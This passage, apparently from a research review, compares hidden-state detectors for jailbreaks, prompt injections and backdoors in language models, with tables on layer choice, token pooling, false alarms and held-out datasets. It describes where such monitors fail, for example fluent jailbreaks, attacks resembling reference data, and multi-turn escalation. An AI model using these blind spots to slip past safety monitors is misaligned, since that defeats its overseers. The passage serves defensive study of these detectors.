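| SGXSTest pairs | 16, 15, 14 | – |
| XSTest | 18, 16, 17 | 0.95 |
| Random prompts from Alpaca and AdvBench | 20, 17, 19 | 0.83 |
| The detector's own training data | 17, 18, 16 | 0.83 |
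| AdvBench requests with the most similar Alpaca prompts | 17, 16, 20 | 0.64 |

The layers selected with every set were between 14 and 20, so the general region doesn't depend on careful pairing. The exact layer varies, and layer 17 had a slightly higher AUROC than layer 16, which ranked first with SGXSTest.

### Strange text early, harmful meaning later

Min and colleagues found that some jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies much earlier in the network. Their detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, scores how unusual each layer's change to the last token's hidden state is, so they could compare depths for different kinds of prompt.

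| Prompt | Layers with the largest anomalies |
|---|---|
| GCG and DAN | 0–5 |
| Softer role-play | 3–12 |
| Plain harmful requests | 12–23 |

This largely reconciles their results with those of Hua and colleagues. A GCG suffix is an unusual sequence of tokens regardless of its meaning, and a DAN script has distinctive phrasing. Plain harmful requests have neither trait, and the layers where they stand out include those selected using the matched questions in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

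The ranges are rough, though, because they cover models with 28 to 48 layers. Layer 23 is close to the end of the smallest model and near the middle of the largest. A large anomaly also isn't necessarily useful for detection, because harmless program code or Base64 might disturb the early layers as much as a GCG suffix does. A detector that relied on those layers would then flag both.

The best layer for detection also depends on the type of ordinary input. Min and colleagues tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model has been asked to process. On Llama-3-8B, inserted text instructions caused the largest shifts at layers 9, 10 and 13 in emails, but at layers 24, 26 and 29 in programming questions. In three of their four models, text instructions in programming questions caused the largest shifts in late layers, although the researchers describe prompt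 injection as a middle-layer signal.

Zhang and colleagues measured how a prompt moves between harmless and harmful neighbours. At each layer, they subtracted the rank of the nearest harmful reference from the rank of the nearest harmless one. One of these ranks is always 1, so a positive result means that the closest reference is harmful. In layers 0 to 9, the different kinds of prompt were still close together. The middle layers again gave the clearest sign of harmful content, since AutoDAN jailbreaks looked most harmful there before moving towards harmless references in later layers.

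Some jailbreaks crossed between the two groups repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the most informative layer varies between prompts as well as between models, so their detector, MTK, uses every layer. The plots support this for AutoDAN, but other attacks could follow different paths.

### Alert and the shallow layers

The division between form in early layers and meaning in later ones does not explain every result. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that uses the fourth layer on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, then tested whether it would recognise jailbreaks as harmful.

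One group of researchers chose the layer by measuring how much the distributions of hidden states differed between harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and AutoDAN jailbreaks. They used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The differences were largest at the third and fourth layers. Strange attack text can't explain this pattern between harmless and plain harmful prompts, since both use ordinary language.

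The two detectors may use different layers because they combine tokens differently. This may be a better explanation than differences in vocabulary between harmful and everyday prompts, since Hua and colleagues' test with random Alpaca and AdvBench prompts had the same differences and still selected layers 17 to 20. Alert averages over the whole prompt, and in a shallow layer each token's vector still mostly reflects the token itself, so the average summarises the prompt's vocabulary. The last-token state can contain that information only after attention has gathered it from earlier positions. Comparing both ways of combining tokens at every layer would test this explanation directly, but no experiment has yet done so.

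Lin and colleagues say that lower layers were also important for HiddenDetect, the detector based on refusal words, and that this is consistent with their own result. However, Hua and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on layers 16 to 29 of LLaVA.

### Activations from inside a layer

Alert doesn't use the hidden state itself. In many current models, the feed-forward block of each layer computes two vectors from its input $x$ and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate:

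$$h = c \odot g, \qquad c = W_c\,x, \qquad g = \sigma(W_g\,x)$$

Here $W_c$ and $W_g$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Lin and colleagues call $c$ the context features and $g$ the gating features. They suspected that multiplying the two could suppress a safety signal, because a large value in one vector is lost if the matching value in the other is near zero.

To check, they looked for coordinates on which jailbreaks resemble plain harmful requests while harmless prompts differ from both. For each coordinate $i$ and type of prompt $p$, they computed

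$$\mathrm{RD}(i,p) = \frac{\left|\,\mathrm{mean}_i(p)-\mathrm{mean}_i(\text{harmful})\,\right|}{\mathrm{sd}_i(\text{harmful})}$$

The ideal coordinate has a high value for harmless prompts and a low value for jailbreaks. In the 200 best coordinates of the context and gating features, values for jailbreaks stayed below 1, while values for harmless prompts often exceeded 1. In the 200 best coordinates of the hidden states, values for both kinds of prompt stayed below 1.

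The comparison somewhat favours the context and gating features. In Llama-3-8B, each of those vectors has 14,336 coordinates and the hidden state has 4,096, so their best 200 are a more extreme selection than the hidden state's. A detector can also combine many individually weak coordinates. For both reasons, the results of adding each part of Alert in turn are more informative. This table gives accuracy on AdvBench with Llama-3-8B for AutoDAN, the optimisation-based Adaptive Attack, and CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task.

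| Version of the detector | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three changes | 48.6% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
| Fourth layer | 49.0% | 64.9% | 93.8% |
| Fourth layer, context and gating features | 93.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| The same, with weighted tokens | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Switching to the context and gating features made by far the largest difference on AutoDAN, where the F1 score had been zero because the classifier flagged no jailbreaks. The classifier had learned from plain requests, so its threshold may simply have been wrong for jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not AUROC, so hidden states at the fourth layer might separate the prompts better than the table suggests.

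### The last token or an average

On LLaVA, Hua and colleagues compared the last-token state with an average over the last five tokens and an average over the whole prompt. These are the results at layer 16:

| Tokens used | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest-neighbour | Accuracy, Mahalanobis | Accuracy, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.986 | 0.977 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Average of last five | 0.925 | 0.908 | 81.0% | 85.5% |
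| Average of all tokens | 0.738 | 0.727 | 68.5% | 68.6% |

The last token was clearly best for both scores, and the ranking was the same at layers 14 and 15. Hua and colleagues conclude that irrelevant tokens obscure the safety signal. Images probably make this worse, because in a prompt with 576 image tokens and 20 text tokens, the text would contribute only about 3% of the average. Averaging might therefore weaken the signal less on text-only prompts.

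The poor result for the five-token average doesn't rule out using five tokens, because a detector can keep them separate instead of averaging them. RTV, the detector based on refusal cosines, keeps a separate value for each of the last five positions, and HSF concatenates the vectors from several final tokens.

Alert keeps the average but gives less weight to unusual tokens. Lin and colleagues first split jailbreaks by hand into the harmful request and the surrounding template. Features from the templates lay further from the averages for ordinary and plain harmful prompts than features from the requests did. They then gave token $i$, with feature vector $t_i$, the weight

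$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert t_i-v\rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert t_j-v\rVert}}$$

where $v$ is the average token vector for harmless prompts. They computed a second set of weights from the average for harmful prompts and took the mean of the two. If three tokens are at distances 1, 1 and 3 from $v$, their weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

The usual one-class anomaly score treats the strange tokens of a GCG suffix as evidence of an attack, but Alert treats them as noise that hides the request. Alert's approach should suit attacks that leave the request readable, but it could discard the important part of a prompt if the request itself is in Base64. In the ablation, weighting raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.6% on AutoDAN and by less than one percentage point on the other attacks.

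The best token position may also depend on what the detector is meant to find. Zhao, Huang and their co-authors found that prompts cluster by harmfulness at the user's last word, so a jailbreak that suppresses refusal might still be recognisable there. Hua and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that position by itself.

### One layer or all of them

A detector that uses every layer avoids having to choose one. To test the benefit, Min and colleagues compared their full method with a version that uses only the third layer from the end, on 14 combinations of task and backdoor per model.

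| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all layers prevented a serious failure on Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-layer version missed 70% of attacks with one backdoor. On Gemma-2-9B, most of the signal was in layers near the end of the network, and the other layers mainly added false alarms. The gain on Qwen2.5-14B is hard to interpret because the all-layer version's false-positive rate was also nearly five percentage points higher.

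Adding layers can hide a strong signal. For one backdoor on Llama-3-8B, the single-layer version missed 0.5% of attacks and the full method missed 30%. Both would probably behave differently on jailbreaks, which Min and colleagues found most anomalous in earlier layers.

### What transfers to another model

A layer that works in one model may not work at the same number or relative depth in another. Hua and colleagues' selection procedure chose layers about halfway through LLaVA's language model but around three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-VL. The third layer from the end worked for detecting backdoors on Gemma-2-9B but failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Hua and colleagues' procedure takes less than five minutes on one GPU, so an operator can rerun it for each new model.

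Lin and colleagues used the fourth layer on Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with average accuracies of 96%, 90% and 94%. All three models have 32 layers, so these results are little evidence about deeper or shallower models. False alarms varied more than the averages suggest. On XSTest, whose harmless questions look dangerous, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that Alert wrongly flagged 3 of 39 harmless prompts on Llama-3-8B, 11 on Vicuna-7B and 1 on Mistral-7B. Even if the fourth layer works on other models, an operator would need to set a new threshold for each one.

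The last token is plausibly a better choice in general, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt. But Hua and colleagues' direct comparison covers only LLaVA, and Alert shows that a suitable average can work in a shallow layer, so layer and token position need to be tested together.

### Tuning on the test attacks

Trying many layers and reporting the best one makes a detector look better than it is. In Min and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B, the single-layer and all-layer versions missed an average of 9.7% and 9.4% of backdoor attacks, respectively. Picking the better version for each of the 14 combinations after seeing the results would lower the average to 6.3%, but an operator facing a new attack would not know which version to use.

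Chance adds to this bias. Hua and colleagues tried 25 ways of clustering their reference data for the Mahalanobis score. On LLaVA, eight harmless clusters and one harmful cluster gave the best F1 score, 0.922, compared with 0.912 for their standard method. They kept the standard method because choosing by test performance would be data leakage. The gain may also have been due to chance, since F1 varied by about 1.9 percentage points between runs in their main experiment. If 25 equally good settings were each averaged over 20 such runs, with independent errors, the best would look about 0.8 points better than it was.

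Alert's tests overlap more with the data used to design it. Lin and colleagues chose the fourth layer using AutoDAN, then included AutoDAN among the three test attacks. This probably had little effect, since the move to that layer raised accuracy by only half a percentage point on AutoDAN, compared with 18 points on CodeChameleon. They also chose the context and gating features by examining jailbreaks on AdvBench and Llama-3-8B, which are both in the main test. The results on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with the other two attacks and the other two benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how Alert would handle new cases.

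## Controlled tests of novelty against harmfulness

A one-class score measures how unfamiliar a prompt is, but a plain harmful request can be familiar in every respect except what it asks for. *Teach someone how to engage in cyberbullying* has much the same grammar and length as a request to teach someone public speaking, and its topic, online behaviour, comes up in plenty of harmless questions. If the score responds mainly to form and topic, it will miss the harmful request.

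This argument assumes that harmful meaning alone doesn't move a prompt's hidden state outside the range of harmless prompts. That would be false if a model encoded harmfulness along a direction in which harmless prompts barely vary. A harmful request would then look unfamiliar even if its wording were ordinary, as most of the harmful prompts did in the earlier two-dimensional example.

To find out, an experiment has to vary the content and the jailbreak wrapper separately.

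| | Plain wording | Jailbreak wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | A request for a soup recipe | A DAN script that asks for the recipe |
| Harmful content | The cyberbullying request | A DAN script that asks for the cyberbullying lesson |

Many detection experiments compare only harmless prompts in an ordinary form with harmful prompts in an unusual form. A score for unusual form and a score for harm both distinguish these two groups well.

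### Harmful requests without a jailbreak

Min and colleagues tested the case in the bottom left cell with their one-class detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). They gave it 100 harmful goals with no jailbreak and kept the thresholds they had used for jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained LLMScan on labelled examples of the same goals.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
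|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged by LCF | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Plain harmful goals flagged by LCF | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| LCF's AUROC on the goals | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| LLMScan's AUROC on the goals | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The Llama-3-8B results fit the argument well. LCF missed nearly three-quarters of the plain harmful goals, with an AUROC not far above chance, but flagged 65.5% of prompts with a GCG suffix. On this model, it therefore responded more to the suffix than to the content. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of the plain goals and 99% of the GCG prompts, so the suffix could raise the detection rate only slightly.

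Part of that 92% comes from a looser threshold, since LCF also flagged 22% of harmless prompts on Qwen2.5-14B. But its AUROC was much higher there than on Llama-3-8B. Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent content more richly, which makes harmful content easier to distinguish. The two Qwen models fit this explanation, but size can't be the only factor, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B are almost the same size and their AUROCs differ by nearly 0.2.

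### Harm or writing style

The harmful goals and the harmless prompts came from different collections, so they could also differ in length, style and topic. Both models received the same goals, so these differences alone can't explain why LCF missed goals on Llama-3-8B that it caught on Qwen2.5-14B. But one model's hidden states might reflect writing style more strongly than another's, and LCF would then flag more goals on that model without detecting harm any better.

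Min and colleagues checked the effect of length only for prompt injections, where longer insertions tended to raise the score less. Length is therefore unlikely to explain those results, but this check provides little evidence about short, plain requests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the effect of style directly, using trained probes instead of distance scores. They fitted each probe to the last-token states of harmless prompts from one collection and harmful prompts from another. The probes classified new prompts from the same two collections with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to recognise harm should have classified these rewrites as harmless.

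The table shows how often the probes flagged them when the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca. For the last column, GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing.

| Model | Source of harmful prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
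| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes mostly flagged harmless content written in the style of a collection of harmful prompts, and mostly did not flag it once the style had changed. The effect was strongest for JailbreakBench, where they flagged 91% to 92% of the harmless rewrites.

This casts doubt on the most impressive LCF result. Min and colleagues took their GCG prompts, and probably their plain harmful goals, from JailbreakBench. They calibrated LCF on everyday instructions much like Alpaca's. On Qwen2.5-14B, LCF flagged 92% of the plain harmful goals, but a probe on the same model flagged 91% of JailbreakBench prompts after GPT-4o had removed the harm. A distance score may respond to style differently from a probe, so running LCF on the harmless rewrites would directly test whether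 it flags them too.

LLMScan's near-perfect AUROCs have the same weakness. Min and colleagues conclude from them that the hidden states contain a signal of harmful content that LCF extracts only weakly. However, Wang and colleagues found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, could separate similar pairs of collections with 84% to 100% accuracy, so a detector can score highly on such data without any representation of harm.

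Wang and colleagues' results don't rule out that the hidden states contain information about harm. They trained their probes without harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones, so the training did not favor meaning over style. When they asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct, so the models can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

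Wang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states and found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell in the same clusters. But the plots used PCA, and a signal of harm could lie in the directions PCA discards. A probe trained on such pairs and tested on pairs from another collection would show how much information about harm the hidden states contain.

### The case for screening by typicality

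Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defend the one-class approach in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that a defender should model safe use closely rather than list harmful uses, because attackers can always invent attacks that aren't on the list. They reason that attacks must depart from the regular patterns of natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This may be true of a GCG suffix, but it is doubtful for fluent jailbreaks such as PAIR, which distance scores often miss. It doesn't apply to plain harmful requests, which contain no exploit.

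These experiments use embeddings from separate text models instead of the protected model's hidden states. In one, Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for Euclidean distance. The full system combines neighbour statistics from three text models. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts, while the best existing method tested flagged 75.2%.

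In these benchmarks, though, the harmful texts come from one collection and the safe ones from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which contain instructions and conversations with assistants. A detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would also do very well on OffensEval, so inoffensive tweets would be a better comparison.

The opposite control keeps the harm roughly constant and varies only the novelty. Qian and colleagues came close to this with streams of attack prompts, in which detection of a new attack method depended almost entirely on how far it was from the nearest known method. The pattern held when they divided the data differently, although both divisions used the same stored embeddings. An attack can therefore get a low score just by resembling something in the reference set, even if it is as dangerous as one that scores high.

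### Separating a goal from its framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the novelty of a prompt's framing alone. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each of a set of harmless and jailbreak prompts, changing either the framing or the goal and keeping the other the same. With the plain goals added, the collection has 6,269 prompts.

They then trained a small network to turn each hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. It also penalises overlap between the two vectors and requires the pair to be able to reconstruct the original state.

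Their detector, FrameShield, is a one-class subspace score on the framing vector $v$. It uses about 1,200 harmless prompts to find the mean $\mu$ and the principal directions, then rescales the vector so that harmless prompts have a variance of 1 in every direction:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(v-\mu), \qquad s = \sum_{i=r+1}^{d} z_i^2$$

Here $U$ holds the principal directions, $\Lambda$ holds their variances in descending order, and $d$ is the length of $v$. The score leaves out the first $r$ directions, which account for 80% of the variance, and adds up the squared displacements along the rest. FrameShield therefore looks for unusual framing in directions where harmless framings vary little.

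Across eight models, FrameShield's accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% using the last layer, and from 74% to 94% using a layer chosen with harmless and harmful examples. JBShield, which uses a toxic direction and a jailbreak direction, scored 59% to 75%. Farzam and colleagues point out that FrameShield can generalise to new goals because it relies on framing. For the same reason, it will probably miss a harmful goal in plain wording and flag a harmless goal in a jailbreak framing. The overall accuracies don't show how often it makes either error.

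The separation of framing from goal was also only partial. In the four models covered by the main results on this point, the framing accounted for 22% to 29% of the variance in the framing vector, and the goal still accounted for 18% to 20%. A high FrameShield score could therefore come partly from an unusual goal.

Farzam and colleagues also repeated the training at different layers in the second half of each network. In Llama-2-7B, the goal and framing signals were strongest at different layers, so which signal a distance score detects could depend on the layer.

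### Plain harmful requests as normal

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) treats plain harmful requests as normal by design, since they form one of its two reference clusters. Derya and Sunar report these median scores:

| Test prompts | Number | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 2.7 |
| Plain harmful | 100 | 2.7 |
| Optimised jailbreaks | 164 | 7.1 |

The medians are equal because most prompts in both groups are close to their own cluster. RTV's measurements still separate the groups in a two-dimensional plot, with harmless prompts at one end, harmful ones at the other, and the optimised jailbreaks in between. Without the harmful cluster, RTV would probably give plain harmful requests higher scores than the jailbreaks. Whether a prompt counts as an anomaly therefore depends on what the designer includes in the reference set, as well as on the model.

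RTV relies on the refusal direction to separate the two groups clearly, and computing it requires harmful examples. A detector fitted only to harmless prompts might not find that direction.

RTV relies on the model or another filter to stop plain harmful requests. If a model refuses 95 of 100 such requests, RTV will probably miss the other five, because it flags only about 3% of them. The design is reasonable for a model that refuses reliably, but it gives almost no protection if someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse.

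This difference in purpose also affects what counts as an error. Derya and Sunar count it as a false alarm when a detector flags a plain harmful request, while Hua and colleagues include similar requests among the attacks that their detectors should catch. Detection rates from the two papers can't be compared without adjusting for this.

### Adding harmful references

A detector that has to catch plain harmful requests can use examples of them. Hua and colleagues measured how much this helps JailDAM, the image-and-text detector, by adding a second autoencoder trained on harmful inputs.

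| | Harmless data only | Harmless and harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.789 | 0.915 |
| Detection rate | 70.6% | 93.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 27.1% | 24.4% |

Both versions use the same CLIP embeddings, so the gain comes from the added harmful data. The test also controls for source better than most, because more than half of the harmless inputs and more than half of the harmful ones come from the same two text collections, XSTest and FigTxt. A detector can't separate those inputs just by recognising their source.

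Hua and colleagues added the second autoencoder mainly because one-class detectors raise false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. But at the reported thresholds, most of the improvement came from catching more harmful inputs, and the false-alarm rate hardly changed. This fits the argument that one-class detectors miss harmful inputs that look familiar, although other thresholds could have divided the improvement differently between catching harmful inputs and avoiding false alarms.

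The drawback is that the detector now depends on which harms its designer has collected. Hua and colleagues tested their contrastive detectors on SafeMTData, a set of conversations whose requests look harmless but become increasingly malicious. Both the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour versions failed to detect the attacks when the training data included no examples from this set. Adding 5 to 10 examples greatly improved detection and maintained performance on the original data.

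Even ordinary harmful requests can be missed if they come from an unfamiliar collection. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, then tested them on two others. These are the shares of harmful prompts that the probes caught:

| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% |
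| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The larger model did worse, and using the first or middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the last didn't help. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of these failures. Still, one probe caught only 0.5% of plain harmful requests, which means it learned little about harm that carries over to new data.

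Hua and colleagues' detectors transferred much better, catching 94% to 98% of harmful inputs in a test made up mostly of new collections. Their harmful training data came from three sources instead of one and included both plain requests and jailbreaks, which may have made it harder for the detectors to rely on the style of any one collection. A varied set of harmful examples can therefore cover many requests it doesn't contain, but the SafeMTData result shows that some attacks will get through until someone notices them and adds examples of them to the set.

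## False alarms on harmless but unusual prompts

Harmless prompts can set off a detector for two reasons. Some are unfamiliar, such as a cooking question in a language missing from the reference set. Others resemble harmful requests, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", which Zhang and colleagues quote from the XSTest collection. A one-class distance should be most prone to false alarms on unfamiliar prompts, and a detector that looks for signs of harm to false alarms on prompts that resemble harmful ones.

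### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, isolated the effect of unfamiliarity by changing only the language. They machine-translated 500 harmless conversations, of the same kind as their detector's reference data, into Swahili. The translations were still harmless, so a detector of harm should have let nearly all of them through.

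Their monitor has two parts. One is a guard classifier, trained from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, which rates how unsafe a conversation is. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's last-layer activations and those of safe training conversations. The monitor adds the two scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, d(x)$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of harmful conversation. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

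| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard classifier alone | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili conversations added to the reference data | 7.6% |

The distance caused almost all of these false alarms, since the guard alone raised none. But the guard may have flagged nothing because it recognised nothing in Swahili, and the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations to check this. The choice of $\lambda$ probably made the problem worse, because it gave the distance as much weight as the familiar data allowed.

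Twenty examples can make such a difference if Swahili conversations all lie in roughly the same direction from the English ones. Suppose a new group's centre is at Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the original mean. If examples of the group then make up a small fraction $p$ of the reference data, the estimated variance in that direction grows, and the distance falls to about

$$d' = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1+p\,d^2}}$$

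which is always less than $1/\sqrt{p}$. With 20 examples among 40,000, for instance, a distance of 100 would fall to 41, and even a distance of 1,000 would fall to 45. Feng and colleagues report that single conversations typically have distances of 50 to 100, so a group shift of about 41 would no longer stand out clearly.

Even after the repair, the false-alarm rate of 7.6% is more than seven times the 1% target. The repair also requires an operator to notice which group is missing and someone to check that the added examples are harmless. A mixture of unusual formats and topics might need many more examples than a single language, which is fairly uniform. The added examples also make harmful Swahili conversations look more ordinary. The monitor's average detection rate on the benchmark's harmful conversations stayed the same, but those tests did not include harmful versions of the Swahili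 conversations.

Detectors that catch attacks in rare languages need a similar test. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the detector based on 15 refusal cosines, flagged all 50 Zulu jailbreaks that Derya and Sunar gave it. They did not run it on harmless Zulu prompts, so part of that success could come from the language rather than the attack.

### Unseen harmless data for JailDAM

JailDAM, the autoencoder-based detector for images and text, also misclassifies unfamiliar harmless inputs as attacks. Hua and colleagues first tested it with harmless inputs from the same dataset as its training data, then added others from different datasets, including questions about medical scans.

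| Harmless test data | Precision | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 0.95 | 98% | 0.91 |
| With unseen collections added | 0.57 | 95% | 0.71 |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks in the second test, but it raised about three false alarms for every four attacks it caught, up from about one for every 19 in the first. Precision may have fallen partly because the second test had a larger share of harmless inputs, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell too.

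JailDAM uses CLIP embeddings, so this result is only indirect evidence about hidden states. The Swahili test provides more direct evidence, although it used the activations of a guard model instead of those of the model that answers the user.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors on 500 pseudo-malicious prompts (harmless prompts that look malicious) from the OR-Bench benchmark and 500 GCG jailbreaks. They first set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on ordinary instructions from the Dolly collection. They also retrained every detector except their own, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), with OR-Bench prompts added as harmless examples.

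| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged | GCG detected | Pseudo-malicious flagged after retraining | GCG detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | 5% | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 71% | 8% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 83% | 4% | 80% |
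| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 95% | 2% | 81% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | 95% | – | – |

SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, caught the most attacks but also flagged more than half of the pseudo-malicious prompts, compared with 4% of ordinary instructions. HSF, the last-layer classifier, had a similar problem and also missed most of the attacks. Four of the eight detectors flagged pseudo-malicious prompts about as often as ordinary ones, or less often. They include HiddenDetect and SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt and checks how the answer changes.

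MTK had the lowest false-alarm rate, as it did with pseudo-malicious pictures. However, its reference bank includes 200 prompts from OR-Bench and 300 from Dolly, the source of the ordinary test prompts. The test therefore measures false alarms on new prompts from two sources already in the bank, not on dangerous-looking questions from elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the OR-Bench prompts can't explain MTK's advantage, because the other detectors gained little from training on them. That is true of most of the detectors. For example, SaP's false-alarm rate fell from 3% to 1%, but its detection rate fell from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend, however, halved its false alarms and still caught 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pseudo-malicious prompts MTK flags without any OR-Bench references, which would test their claim directly. They do report that banks without OR-Bench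 had somewhat lower AUROCs than the standard bank, so the OR-Bench prompts may have contributed. The gap between MTK's 2% false-alarm rate and SaP's 3% is also only about five prompts, which could be chance.

None of these eight detectors scores prompts only by their distance from harmless references, so the comparison provides little evidence about how such a score would treat pseudo-malicious text. A contrastive distance could perform poorly on such text because a harmless question about shoplifting shares its topic with the harmful references. TrajGuard's contrastive score raised many false alarms on a mixture of ordinary and pseudo-malicious questions.

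### Holding out whole datasets

An operator can't list every kind of harmless prompt in advance, so the most informative tests use prompts from sources left out of the detector's training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026) holds out one dataset at a time. Its trained probes are logistic regressions on hidden states. The attacks include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, hidden instructions in emails and documents, and attempts to extract a secret password.

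| Model | AUROC, new prompts from familiar datasets | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

One reason for the drop is that hidden states contain a lot of information about a prompt's source. A classifier identified the source dataset from Llama's last-layer states 89% of the time. Most of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can usually get the label right by recognising the source. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information about harm therefore seems to lie in the same directions as the information about the source.

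The same paper includes a direct comparison with a distance score. This contrastive method compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average harmful and average harmless states, using the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B as the probe. These are the false-alarm rates on the five entirely harmless datasets, each held out in turn:

| Held-out dataset | Trained probe | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
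| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| SoftAge (prompt-writing examples) | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied requests) | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% | 7.3% |

The distance score raised fewer false alarms than the probe on every dataset, but it missed more attacks. On LLMail, a collection of emails with hidden malicious instructions, it caught 34% of attacks, compared with 71% for the probe. Its overall accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. Both methods used a default threshold, so the distance score may have raised fewer false alarms only because its threshold was stricter in practice.

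The datasets had the same order of difficulty for both methods, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the hidden states and the choice of reference data than from the scoring rule. This is clearest with the Enron emails, because when they are held out, most of the remaining emails contain attacks, and either method could learn to treat email format as a warning sign. Probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, still flagged 13.5% or 19.5% of the Enron emails, depending on the layer.

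These rates may also be too optimistic. About a tenth of the collection consists of exact duplicates shared between harmless datasets, so some of the "unseen" harmless prompts had appeared in training. Holding out all five harmless datasets at once raised the probe's average false-alarm rate from 5.8% to 9.5%.

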